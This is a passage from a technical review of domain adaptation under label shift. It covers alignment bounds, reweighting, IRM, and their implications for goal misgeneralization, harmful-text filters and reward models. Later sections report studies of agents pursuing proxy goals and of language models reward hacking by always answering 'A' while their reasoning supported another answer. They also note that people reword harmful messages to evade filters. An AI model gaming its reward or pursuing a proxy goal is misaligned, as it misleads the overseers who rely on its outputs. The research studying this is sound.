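When Tachet des Combes and colleagues reduced the source data in the standard digit benchmark, DANN's accuracy fell by 12 points from MNIST to USPS and by 8 points from USPS to MNIST. The smaller training set can't explain much of this, because source-only accuracy fell by only 3 points in the first case and stayed the same in the second. With divergence measured in bits, the Jensen-Shannon bound for these transfers is about 5 and 2 points, respectively.

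The linear bound allows for much larger losses. A Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.14 bits implies a total variation distance between 0.14 and 0.44. On the most unbalanced of the 100 tasks, exact alignment would therefore force at least 14 points of joint error and possibly up to 44.

But the linear bound is this large only if the features are closely aligned, and trained networks don't always align them closely. For the transfer from the reduced USPS to MNIST, the true class weights imply a total variation distance of about 0.21 between the label distributions. With exact alignment and zero source error, target accuracy could be at most 79%, but DANN's best accuracy averaged 87.5%. Unless DANN misclassified at least roughly 9% of the source, its features must have remained partly unaligned.

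Neither bound predicts how much accuracy a trained network will lose. The Jensen-Shannon bound is too weak to explain the larger losses. The linear bound depends on how well the network aligns the features, which varies during training and is hard to measure.

### Does relaxed alignment recover the accuracy?

On the artificial data of Wu and colleagues, relaxed alignment worked well once it allowed enough difference in density. An accurate encoder required $\beta$ to be at least 0.8. With $\beta=4$, all five versions tested reached at least 99.5% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for DANN. With $\beta=2$, four of the five did, and the fifth, a version of the relaxed Wasserstein distance, averaged 66% because some of its runs failed.

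They also tried $\beta=0.5$, which should have been too small. Under that condition, a classifier with no source errors can assign at most 75% of the target to the class that makes up 90% of it, so its target accuracy can't exceed 85%. Three versions averaged between 46% and 79%, below this limit. The other two reached 97.6% and 99.9%, so their training can't have fully enforced the condition. Their success on this test is therefore weak evidence about whether the theory explains why the method works.

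The digit results were less consistent. Sorting with $\beta=4$ beat source-only training in all six settings, but the gain for USPS digits 5 to 9 was only 1.3 points, well within the variation between runs. In that setting, the same method with $\beta=1$ reached 49.1%, about 10 points below source-only training, even though $\beta=1$ is also large enough when half the digits are missing.

Relaxation can also lower accuracy when the class proportions agree. In the transfer from USPS to MNIST with all ten digits, DANN reached 81.9%, while the method that caps the discriminator's output reached 75.4% with $\beta=1$ and only 58.5% with $\beta=4$. A larger $\beta$ gives the encoder more freedom, which seems to have hurt accuracy here.

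Developers would have to choose both the method and $\beta$ without target labels. No choice was best in every test, though sorting with a fairly large $\beta$ did well most often.

### Why does reweighting help?

Tachet des Combes and colleagues created 100 digit tasks, and IWDAN beat DANN on all of them, by an average of 6.6 points. The gains were larger when the label distributions diverged more. IWCDAN, the reweighted version of conditional adversarial training, beat its base method on 94 of the tasks, by an average of 2.3 points.

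These comparisons test whether unequal proportions limited plain alignment, but they omit source-only training, so they can't show how often plain alignment did harm. Tachet des Combes and colleagues kept each base method's original settings instead of tuning IWDAN, so extra tuning is unlikely to explain its better results.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested IWDAN's two changes to DANN separately on the digits with a reduced source, using the true class weights:

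| Method | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| DANN | 83.2% |
| DANN with balanced classification loss | 84.5% |
| DANN with weighted domain loss | 94.4% |
| Both changes | 94.5% |

Almost all the improvement came from changing the distribution that the target features had to match. This supports the theory better than a decline in accuracy during training does, because the rest of the method stayed the same. IWDAN's accuracy also kept improving during training on these data, while DANN's peaked and fell.

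The class weights estimated from DANN's predictions changed similarly, first moving closer to the true weights and then away from them, towards 1. We would expect weights of 1 if the predicted class proportions in the target matched those in the source. So as alignment improved, DANN's predictions matched the true target proportions less closely.

Using the true weights instead of the estimated ones raised accuracy by another 2 to 3 points on the four benchmarks with a reduced source. Errors in the estimated weights therefore reduced accuracy, but by less than using no weights at all.

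Even the true weights left large errors on the harder datasets. On VisDA with a reduced source, they raised accuracy on the real photographs to only 62.1%. Correcting the class proportions doesn't ensure that a photograph of a truck gets the same features as a rendered truck.

Changing the discriminator sometimes helped about as much as adding class weights. On the same VisDA data, conditional adversarial training (CDAN) reached 60.2% without class weights, the same as IWDAN, and 65.8% with them. CDAN is subject to the same lower bound as DANN, but a method's error can be well above that bound, so CDAN can still improve on DANN. The classifier's predictions may have helped CDAN's discriminator match features of the same class.

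### A broader test

Those experiments date from 2019 and 2020 and rely heavily on handwritten digits. *RLSbench* (2023) is a benchmark for cases where both the class proportions and the inputs within each class may change. It tests domain adaptation methods across a range of datasets and degrees of label shift.

Popular adaptation methods often beat source-only training when the target had the same class proportions as the source. As the proportions diverged, the methods tended to do worse, and under severe changes they fell below source-only training. This confirms the main warning, but methods that don't align features showed the same pattern, so the lower bounds can't be the whole explanation.

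Two existing repairs often failed to improve on source-only training: IW-CDANN, an importance-weighted form of conditional adversarial training, and SENTRY, a self-training method designed for label shift. Tachet des Combes and colleagues found gains from reweighting in nearly every case, but they mostly compared each method with its unweighted version, so a reweighted method could show a gain and still do worse than source-only training.

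*RLSbench* proposes a different correction, which can be added to any adaptation method. It has two parts.

1. During training, sample the source so that every class is equally common. Sample the target so that every predicted class is equally common, since the true classes are unknown.
2. After training, estimate the class proportions in the target and adjust the classifier's predictions to fit them.

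In the pet example, a classifier that correctly labels 90% of each class predicts "cat" for 70% of the home photos. If developers draw half of each target batch from the predicted cats and half from the predicted dogs, about 61% of the batch will show cats. The gap to a balanced source falls from 25 points to 11, and the error that exact alignment would force falls by the same amount.

The second part corrects for the balanced training data. Suppose the classifier gives a blurred photo a 40% probability of showing a cat. If an estimated 75% of the home photos show cats, the correction raises that probability to 67%, and the prediction changes from "dog" to "cat".

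With this correction, several existing methods did significantly better than source-only training when class proportions differed. They included conditional adversarial training, FixMatch (which trains the network on its own confident predictions) and BN-adapt (which recalculates the network's normalization statistics on target data). These methods also did significantly better than IW-CDANN and SENTRY.

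Like estimated class weights, the correction still relies on the network's predictions, so it can't reveal swapped classes. Good average results on a benchmark suggest that such complete failures are uncommon there, but they could still occur in a new target domain. A similar correction made performance worse on average in the 2026 tests on natural text datasets.

The earlier experiments used digit networks and ResNet-50 models, so they don't show how much alignment would help or hurt with features from large vision-language models, which learn from images and their captions. The lower bounds still apply to those features. If better features raise source-only accuracy further above the ceiling, exact alignment can reduce accuracy by more when the class proportions differ.

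## Would a different kind of invariance do better?

Other kinds of invariance can avoid the error that aligning features must cause when class proportions differ between domains. Developers can align the features separately within each class, or look for features that give the same label probabilities in every domain. A perfect classifier can meet either requirement, whatever the class proportions. But each requirement suits only some kinds of data, and methods built on them have not consistently beaten ordinary training.

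### Three requirements

For any two domains $D$ and $D'$, an encoder has

- aligned features if $p_D(z)=p_{D'}(z)$,
- class-wise aligned features if $p_D(z\mid y)=p_{D'}(z\mid y)$ for every class $y$, and
- stable label probabilities if $p_D(y\mid z)=p_{D'}(y\mid z)$.

Generalized label shift is another name for class-wise alignment, and stable label probabilities are covariate shift applied to the features.

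Suppose again that cats appear in 50% of the shop's photos and 75% of the home photos. The table describes three encoders that each output one bit.

| Feature | Share of product photos | Share of home photos | Cats among these product photos | Cats among these home photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright cat | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Anything else | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Pointed ears | 50% | 65% | 80% | 92% |
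| Other ears | 50% | 35% | 20% | 43% |
| Small animal | 50% | 81% | 90% | 90% |
| Large animal | 50% | 19% | 10% | 10% |

Each of the three encoders meets only one requirement. The encoder that detects upright cats has aligned features, because all the shop's cats sit upright but only two thirds of the cats at home do. The ear encoder is class-wise aligned, because 80% of cats and 20% of dogs have pointed ears in both domains. The size encoder has stable label probabilities.

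### Which requirements can hold together?

If the source and target have different class proportions, they can't have both the same feature distribution and the same label probabilities given the features, because the proportion of each class in a domain is the average of its probability over that domain's features.

More training domains don't remove this conflict. In *Representation via Representations*, Deng, Ding and colleagues (2020) train an encoder on data from many domains, such as hospitals, against a discriminator that guesses which domain each example came from. They prove that as the number of domains grows, the adversarial loss approaches a measure of how far apart the feature distributions are. With a flexible enough discriminator, this measure is smallest only when all the distributions are identical. But if 10% of patients have a disease in one hospital and 40% in another,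 exact alignment forces a joint error of at least 0.30 across the two.

Class-wise alignment and stable label probabilities can hold together, but only for features that separate the classes completely. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p_D(\text{cat}\mid z)}{p_D(\text{dog}\mid z)}=\frac{p_D(z\mid \text{cat})}{p_D(z\mid \text{dog})}\times\frac{p_D(\text{cat})}{p_D(\text{dog})} .$$

Class-wise alignment keeps the middle ratio the same. The last ratio is 1 in the shop and 3 at home, so the odds that an animal with given features is a cat are three times as high at home. For pointed ears, the odds rise from 4 to 12. The odds stay the same for every feature value only if they are always zero or infinite, which means that no feature value occurs in both cats and dogs.

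With more than two classes, those with the same class weight can share a feature value. For example, if dogs and rabbits both become half as common, an encoder can map a dog and a rabbit to the same feature value and still meet both requirements.

Fairness researchers have found the same conflicts with groups of people in place of domains. Equalized odds, which requires the same rate of each kind of mistake in both groups, corresponds to class-wise alignment. Predictive rate parity, which requires a given prediction to be right equally often in both groups, corresponds to stable label probabilities. Zhao and colleagues' paper on fair representations cites Chouldechova's 2017 proof that an imperfect deterministic classifier can't satisfy both when the groups' proportions of positive labels differ. For example, a classifier that calls every animal with pointed ears a cat misclassifies the same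 share of cats in both domains, and the same share of dogs, but its "cat" predictions are right 80% of the time in the shop and 92% of the time at home.

Aligning the overall feature distributions conflicts even more severely with aligning them within each class. If the source and target contain cats and dogs in different proportions, both alignments can hold only if cats and dogs have the same feature distribution, in which case the features contain no information about the label.

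### How the causes of the data matter

When the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, it is reasonable to require class-wise alignment, but not to require that the probability of a label given the features stay the same across domains. For example, a coughing patient is more likely to have the disease during an epidemic.

When the inputs cause the label, the probability of the label given the inputs can stay the same across domains while the distribution of inputs within each class changes. For example, asbestos exposure causes lung disease, and the risk at a given level of exposure may be the same in a mining town as in a university town. But patients in the mining town will have had more exposure on average, so class-wise alignment fails.

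*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) develops this idea for inputs affected by nuisance factors. Its example is a system that screened retinal photos for diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand. The system's accuracy varied between clinics, partly because of room lighting and worn cameras. Lighting changes the photo and doesn't cause the disease, but the two could still be associated, for instance if staff more often leave the light on for patients with poor eyesight. That association may differ between clinics.

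The ideal encoder would give the same features if the lighting had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Wang and Veitch prove that such an encoder meets a different requirement in each of three causal structures:

| Causal structure | Example | What the ideal encoder satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | Retinal disease and photos | Class-wise alignment |
| The inputs include causes and effects of the label, all affected by nuisance factors | Disease and a range of medical tests | Stable label probabilities |
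| A nuisance factor and the label share a hidden cause, but the label does not cause the input | Review text and whether a reader finds it helpful | Aligned features |

Plain alignment is the right requirement only for the review example, where the nuisance factor is how upbeat the reviewer is. The association between this factor and helpfulness may differ between books and electronics. But Wang and Veitch note that the relation between the text and its helpfulness can also change between product types. So even where plain alignment removes the right information, it doesn't guarantee accuracy in a new domain.

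The guarantee is better when the label causes the input. The ideal encoder then satisfies generalized label shift, so only a change in class proportions can change the total error.

The theorem works in only one direction, so an encoder can meet the matching requirement and still depend on the lighting. If developers enforce the wrong requirement, they may even make the encoder depend more on the lighting. Wang and Veitch also leave open how often real differences between domains fit their framework.

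Methods based on conditionally invariant components look for parts of the input whose distribution within each class is the same in all domains. If several training domains have labels, developers can directly compare the features of one class, such as cats, across them. This prevents cross-label matching among the training domains, but the features of cats may still differ in a new domain. Goddard and Xiang (2026) point out in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* that these methods assume such components exist, and that the general problem, in which some inputs cause the label and others result from it, remains open.

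Another way to remove nuisance factors is to vary them artificially, for example by changing a photo's brightness while keeping its label. Wang and Veitch prove that if developers can generate every such variation and require the features to stay the same, they get the ideal encoder for any of the three structures. In practice, developers rarely know all the variations, and some changes can make the label wrong, since changing a bird's colour might turn it into a different species.

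### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the best-known attempt to learn stable label probabilities from several labelled training domains. Suppose cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the photos from one country and 90% of those from another. A classifier trained on all the photos together may learn to recognize pasture. But the association between pasture and cows differs between the countries, so it may not hold elsewhere.

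*Invariant Risk Minimization* gives a regression example in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ both have variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. If we predict $Y$ from $X_1$ alone, the best coefficient is 1 in both domains. If we use both inputs, the best coefficients are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first domain but 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Only the rule that uses $X_1$ alone stays the same. Plain alignment would reject $X_1$ because its distribution differs between the domains.

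IRM therefore looks for an encoder on which one classifier is optimal in every training domain. If $R_e$ is the loss in training domain $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{g,h}\ \sum_e R_e(h\circ g)\quad\text{such that } h \text{ minimizes } R_e(\,\cdot\circ g)\text{ for every } e .$$

This is hard to optimize, since checking the condition means solving another training problem for each domain. The practical version, IRMv1, trains a single network $f$ and asks whether multiplying its output by some number $w$ would lower the loss in any domain:

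$$\min_f\ \sum_e\left[R_e(f)+\alpha\left(\frac{\partial R_e(w f)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

The penalty is positive in any domain where slightly larger or smaller outputs would reduce the loss. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) proposes an extension of IRM and notes that IRM's main generalization guarantee covers linear encoders and classifiers trained on sufficiently diverse domains.

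The conflict between class-wise alignment and stable label probabilities also affects IRM. When labels cause inputs and the class proportions vary, Wang and Veitch show that usually no encoder satisfies IRM's condition. They propose weighting the examples so that every domain has the same class proportions. With equal weight on cats and dogs, animals with pointed ears are cats 80% of the time both in the shop and at home. Wang and Veitch say that IRM users often already do this without reporting it, and they treat it as a change in the causal assumption. In a simplified version of IRM's own demonstration with coloured digits, IRM failed when the class proportions differed between domains.

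### How many training domains does IRM need?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model where each input is built from invariant features, which have the same relation to the label in every domain, and environmental features, whose relation to the label varies by domain. Both are normally distributed within each class. If everything is linear, IRM is guaranteed to find the invariant features only when there are more training domains than environmental features.

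For example, suppose there are two training domains and two environmental features, each with a variance of 1 within a class. In the first domain, cats average 3 on the first feature and 1 on the second. In the second domain, they average 1 on the first feature and 3 on the second. Dogs have the negatives of these averages in each domain.

Each environmental feature's relation to the label changes between the domains, but the sum of the two features averages 4 for cats and −4 for dogs in both, so it passes IRM's test. If the only invariant feature averages 2 for cats and −2 for dogs, also with a variance of 1, a classifier that uses it alone has an error of 2.3%. Adding the sum reduces the training error to 0.03%, so IRM keeps it. But if cats average −1 and −3 on the environmental features in a new domain, this classifier is wrong 88% of the time.

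A third training domain where cats average 3 on both features would expose the problem, because the sum would average 6 there. But images may have hundreds of environmental features, and few datasets have that many domains.

For nonlinear encoders, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a network that uses only the invariant features near the training data and all the features elsewhere. With 1,000 environmental features, it can match the ideal predictor on all but about 3 in $10^{14}$ training examples, and its penalty is close to zero. In a domain far enough from the training domains, it behaves like an ordinarily trained network on nearly every input. If the environmental features are associated with the opposite labels there, its error can exceed 97%.

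This proves that a network can have a low IRM loss without being invariant far from the training data. It does not prove that gradient-based training would find such a network, which has to treat the area around the training data as a special case.

### A failure of the practical version

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRMv1 can fail with only two features. Suppose feature $a$ describes the animal and feature $b$ the background, and each is 1 if it suggests a cat and −1 if it suggests a dog. The animal feature is right 90% of the time in every domain. The background feature is right 89% of the time in one training domain, 60% in the other, and 10% in a new domain. The label is also 1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and the label.

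| Method | Prediction | Average training loss | Loss in new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $0.72a+0.21b$ | 0.162 | 0.28 |
| IRMv1 with a strict penalty | $0.63a+0.33b$ | 0.169 | 0.38 |
| Full IRM | $0.80a$ | 0.180 | 0.18 |

IRMv1 relies on the background even more than ordinary training does. Rescaling its prediction wouldn't lower the loss in either training domain, so the penalty is zero. This is true however reliable the background is, so adding domains wouldn't make the penalty positive.

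Full IRM rejects this prediction because it also checks individual feature values. When the two readings disagree, the animal reading is right 53% of the time in the first training domain and 86% in the second, so no single classifier can be optimal in both.

The example is more relevant to confidence than to classification errors. All three predictions have the same sign as $a$, so if we use them only to choose between cat and dog, each is wrong 10% of the time in every domain.

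### Repairs to IRM

Kamath and colleagues attribute the problem to the gap between IRMv1 and the full objective, so a better penalty might help. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes one called MRI, which keeps the average prediction for each class the same across domains. This is a weak form of class-wise alignment. In the two-feature example, the average IRMv1 prediction for cats is 0.76 in one training domain and 0.57 in the other, so the new penalty would detect the changing background.

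The paper compares the methods on two tests with coloured digits, using two ways of optimizing each invariance penalty. The table gives the better test loss for each method. The oracle shows what is possible without the misleading colours.

| Method | First digit test | Second digit test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.44 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| MRI | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Oracle | 0.58 | 0.24 |

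A classifier that always gives each of two classes a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69. IRMv1's result on the first test is therefore much better than ordinary training but no better than guessing. MRI did well on the second test and only slightly better than guessing on the first. The researchers deliberately built a misleading cue into each test, which favours methods of this kind.

Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang (2023) require less invariance. In *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances*, they assume that only some of the hidden factors behind the data stay stable across domains, and train an autoencoder without labels to separate those factors from the rest. They prove that this works if the data are a polynomial function of the factors and the domains differ in enough ways. In one version, where several factors change at once, the method needs on the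 order of 1,000 domains for ten factors and a 5% chance of failure. It needs many more if only the range of each stable factor stays the same.

### Partial invariance

The label probabilities may change in ways that no encoder can prevent. Goddard and Xiang deal with this by splitting them into a part that stays the same and a part that developers can estimate from unlabelled target data:

$$p_D(y\mid x)=\rho_y\big(x,\psi_D(x)\big).$$

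The function $\rho_y$ is the same in every domain. The function $\psi_D$ can change, but it doesn't involve the labels.

Suppose we want to know what share of patients of a certain age in a new hospital have a disease. The disease raises the level of a blood marker. In the training hospitals, patients of this age average 8 on the marker if they have the disease and 4 if they don't. In the new hospital, patients of this age average 5. If the disease affects the marker in the same way there, the share $s$ who have the disease satisfies $8s+4(1-s)=5$, so $s=0.25$.

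This resembles estimating class weights from a confusion matrix, except that it uses a blood marker instead of the classifier's predictions and repeats the calculation separately for each age. It allows the relation between age and disease to change completely between hospitals, which would violate IRM's condition.

The method needs a marker that the label affects in the same way everywhere. If the new hospital's equipment reads one unit too high, the estimate rises from 25% to 50%. The classifier's inputs must include every other cause of the marker, but nothing that the disease affects. With three classes, developers need two such markers, unless they assume a particular form for the label probabilities, such as a logistic model.

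The classifier predicts the disease from age alone and uses the marker only to estimate average risk. In this example, it would call every patient of that age healthy and be wrong about a quarter of them, even though their individual marker levels might identify many of the sick ones.

Goddard and Xiang's method consistently outperformed the methods they compared it with, both on simulated data and on measurements from a physical apparatus with controllable light. It searches over combinations of input variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the method suits tables of measurements better than raw images.

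### Comparisons with ordinary training

According to Wang and Veitch, many methods help in some situations, but none consistently does better than ordinary training on the pooled data from all domains. Artificially varied training data usually helps, sometimes dramatically. They cite three broad comparisons: DomainBed (2020), by two of the people who proposed IRM; WILDS (2021); and a study by Wiles and colleagues (2021).

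Wang and Veitch suggest that researchers often tested the wrong kind of invariance. In many of the benchmark tasks the label causes the input, so class-wise alignment is the natural choice, but the methods in WILDS did not include it. They give the same explanation for the gains that Tachet des Combes and colleagues found from reweighting. The explanation is plausible, but Wang and Veitch proposed it after seeing the results. A stronger test would be to choose the method for each task from its causal structure before measuring any accuracy.

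## Could aligned features keep a learned goal or safety classifier reliable after deployment?

Aligned features can't guarantee that a learned goal or safety classifier stays reliable after deployment. An unintended goal can satisfy an alignment penalty as well as the intended one does. If harmful text is much rarer in use than in the training data, a safety classifier with exactly aligned features must make errors. Alignment has improved some reward models, but those tests didn't vary the class proportions.

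### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. A system that gets stuck or acts at random has a different problem, because it is no longer competent.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game where an agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained the agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always next to a wall at the right end of the level, and reaching it gave the only reward.

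They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. When they made the end wall passable, the agent kept going right and passed through it all 114 times it got there. So "move right" is a better description of what it had learned than "find the coin" or "find the wall".

### Two goals that alignment can't tell apart

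We can treat the training levels as the source domain and the deployment levels as the target. Rewards serve as labels, and developers have them only for the source.

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a level that contains a coin and a flag, and it has to go to the coin's side. The coin and the flag are each on the left in half the levels and on the right in the other half. In training they are always on the same side, but at deployment their sides are independent.

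| What the encoder keeps | Best accuracy in training | Aligned? | Accuracy of the same rule at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the coin | 100% | Yes | 100% |
| Side of the flag | 100% | Yes | 50% |
| Both | 100% | No | 50% to 100%, depending on the rule |

An encoder that keeps both the coin's side and the flag's side isn't aligned, because the two are on opposite sides in half the deployment levels and in none of the training levels. An ideal discriminator could use this difference to identify the domain 75% of the time. The penalty therefore pushes the encoder to drop one of the two, but it is zero whichever one the encoder drops. The encoder has the same choice between the animal and the background in the four-quadrant example.

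In CoinRun, aligning features between the training and test levels might even favour the wrong goal. The coin is always beside the end wall in training but can be anywhere in the test levels, so a feature that tracks the coin's position has a different distribution in the two sets of levels. A feature that tracks the distance to the end of the level could have much the same distribution in both.

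Which feature the agent follows must depend on something other than the training reward, and it isn't easy to predict. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour rather than shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape tended to matter more than colour. They trained agents in over 100 ways and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Goals from an early stage of training often persisted after a later stage that rewarded something else, and reversing the order of two stages could change which objects an agent preferred.

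### A language model that always answers A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran a similar experiment on language models. They trained the models with reinforcement learning on 1,266 multiple-choice maths questions where the correct answer was always option A, then tested them on 135 questions with the options shuffled. Every reward in training was correct, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A.

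The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 26% of the test questions right and chose A 99% of the time. After the same training with shuffled options, it got about 67% right. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, while the larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate.

Some models could still do the maths. A language model judged that in 66% of the answers from Qwen2.5-3B, the reasoning supported the correct option but Qwen chose a wrong one. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, gave 19%. Although the figures differ widely, both suggest that Qwen had kept some of its ability and was using it for the wrong goal.

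We can use the linear bound to work out what exact alignment would do in Mishra and colleagues' experiment, although they didn't align any features. The correct letter is A for all the training questions and, if the shuffling is even, for a quarter of the test questions. The total variation distance between the label distributions is therefore 0.75. A model with aligned features and no training error must always answer A, so its test accuracy can't exceed 25%. Exact alignment would have forced the larger Qwen2.5 models to take the shortcut they avoided under ordinary training.

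### Examples on which the goals disagree

To distinguish two goals, developers need cases where the goals call for different actions, together with the correct label or reward. In the game with the flag, developers could identify the right goal from one rewarded level with the coin and flag on opposite sides. Training a network to pursue that goal takes more such levels. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

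A small share of training levels where the right and wrong goals disagree may not be enough to teach the right one, because an agent with the wrong goal loses little reward on average. Suppose it earns 1 on every ordinary level and 0 on the 1% of levels where the goals disagree. Its average is 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible reward may produce this agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this argument. In its experiments with three maze games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until levels where the goals disagree made up about 10% of the training levels in two games and about 1% in the third.

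They propose choosing training levels where the agent's reward falls furthest short of what it could have earned. If the agent always runs to the corner where the cheese usually is, it does badly when the cheese is elsewhere, so training uses more of those levels. In this game, every version of the method learned the right goal when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. But in a game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it misjudged how much reward was available.

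The method assumes that developers can train on the levels where the goals disagree and that the reward is reliable there. Unlabelled data from deployment satisfies neither assumption. It can show that the coin is no longer at the end of the level, but not whether the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin or the end. *CoinRun* (2023) reports correct goal generalization in an agent that kept learning on the test levels without any reward. Because the unlabelled data fit both goals, this success must depend partly on a preference built into the agent's training method.

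Other kinds of invariance have the same limitation. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse training environments might help, but "move right" is as stable as "find the coin" if every environment has the coin at the end of the level.

### A filter for harmful text

For a safety classifier, the class proportions may be a bigger problem. Developers often want to train on about as many harmful examples as harmless ones, but harmful messages may be rare in real traffic. To illustrate the theorem with hypothetical numbers, suppose 50% of the training texts are harmful and 1% of the messages after deployment are.

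If the features are perfectly aligned and the classifier makes no training errors, it flags half of all traffic. Out of a million messages, 10,000 are harmful and the classifier flags 500,000. Even if it catches every harmful message, it also flags 490,000 harmless ones, so its error is at least 49%. If it misses every harmful message, its error is 51%.

Alignment therefore does far more harm here than the errors of an ordinary imperfect classifier would. Suppose a filter trained only on source data catches 95% of harmful messages and flags 2% of harmless ones, in both domains. It flags about 29,000 messages out of a million, and its error is 2%.

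Partial alignment can also force errors. For a filter to make no errors in either domain, an ideal discriminator must be able to identify the domain from the filter's features at least 74.5% of the time. If developers train the features until that figure falls to 55%, the joint error is at least 39%.

Class weights would remove this conflict. Each harmful training text would count 0.02 times in the domain loss and each harmless one 1.98 times. But the weights are hard to estimate when one class is so rare. If the filter's false alarm rate rises from 2% in training to 3% after deployment, the filter flags 3.9% of messages. The standard correction, which assumes the false alarm rate is still 2%, then estimates that 2.1% of messages are harmful, about twice the true share.

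*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) describes a filter that aligns features through domain-adversarial training to adapt models from public datasets to production traffic. The filter also uses active learning, which selects useful production examples for labelling, to refine the model. These labels could correct errors that alignment alone can't detect.

### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model. It usually learns from pairs of responses in which people have labelled the one they prefer. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) align features to transfer these preferences to a domain that has no labelled pairs. Their method, DIAL, trains a 2-billion-parameter language model to rank the source pairs correctly while reducing the Wasserstein distance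 between source and target features.

The table gives average accuracy at choosing the preferred response in the target.

| Source and target | Source-only | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English posts; Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Posts rewritten in formal English; the original posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled safety examples; the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |

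DIAL matched training on target labels in the translation test, though both were right only about two thirds of the time. It helped less when transferring from short arguments to full student essays, where it raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.508 to 0.556. A method that added a text-generation loss instead of alignment reached 0.562, and training on target labels reached 0.855.

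These results are good evidence that alignment can help when the class proportions match, but none of the tests varied the proportions. If the unlabelled target data includes both responses from every pair, half the responses in each domain are preferred and half are rejected, so the lower bounds are zero.

Cross-label matching can still occur when label proportions are equal, as in an example from Wu and Choudhury. The task is to find the odd one out. Each source list contains fruits and one vegetable, while each target list contains vegetables and one fruit. If we take one correct and one incorrect answer from each list, half the answers in each domain are fruits. An encoder that keeps only the type of food therefore aligns the two domains perfectly, but the rule "not fruit" picks the correct answer in every source pair and the incorrect answer in every target pair.

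Their bound on the target error contains only the source error and a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the domains. Here, both terms can be close to zero on learned features while the target error is close to 1, so the bound would also need a term like the best joint error.

DIAL did better than source-only training in all 20 transfers between food categories, raising average accuracy from 32% to 56%. The odd item could come from any of four other categories, which probably made a complete swap less likely. Wu and Choudhury suggest using more diverse target data for this reason.

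They also realigned the reward model while using it to train a language model, with the original preference data as the source and the language model's latest responses as the target. The proportions of good and bad responses can change in this setting, because training is supposed to make good responses more common. Suppose 50 of every 100 source responses are good, and 90 of every 100 latest responses are. A reward model that separates the source perfectly and has exactly aligned features would give low scores to 50 of every 100 latest responses, and at least 40 of those 50 would be good. In their experiment, which used prompts that a model should either answer or refuse, realignment sped up training and improved results on held-out prompts. So alignment can help in this setting too, at least when it is only partial.

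*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) uses an adversary to remove information about which of two objectives a training example belongs to. It reports less overfitting and better generalization to unfamiliar examples where the objectives are inconsistent. Each objective has its own reward head, so the lower bounds for a shared classifier don't apply.

### Systems that change their own inputs

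The theorems assume that each input has a fixed label probability in each domain and that the two input distributions don't change while we measure the errors. An agent's actions affect what it encounters next, so the target distribution depends partly on the agent.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that collects apples while monsters chase it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn no reward. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. The agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced levels without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

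The agent created the new conditions by playing well. If developers had collected unlabelled data with a weaker agent, they might have seen few levels without monsters and so aligned the features to the wrong target. They could collect new data as the agent changes, as Wu and Choudhury did with the language model's responses, but the new data would still lack labels.

Another of Shah and colleagues' examples has no separate deployment phase. An agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As it got better at chopping, it cleared almost all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. An error rate would not describe this well, because whether the agent should chop a tree depends on how many are left, and each choice affects the later ones.

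So we can't use the text filter's 49% error to estimate a similar figure for an agent. The argument about the coin and the flag does apply to an agent, because it requires only that two goals earn the same reward in training.

Even a text filter can change its own inputs if people reword harmful messages to get past it. The lower bound still applies to each day's traffic, but features that developers aligned with last month's messages may no longer be aligned with today's.
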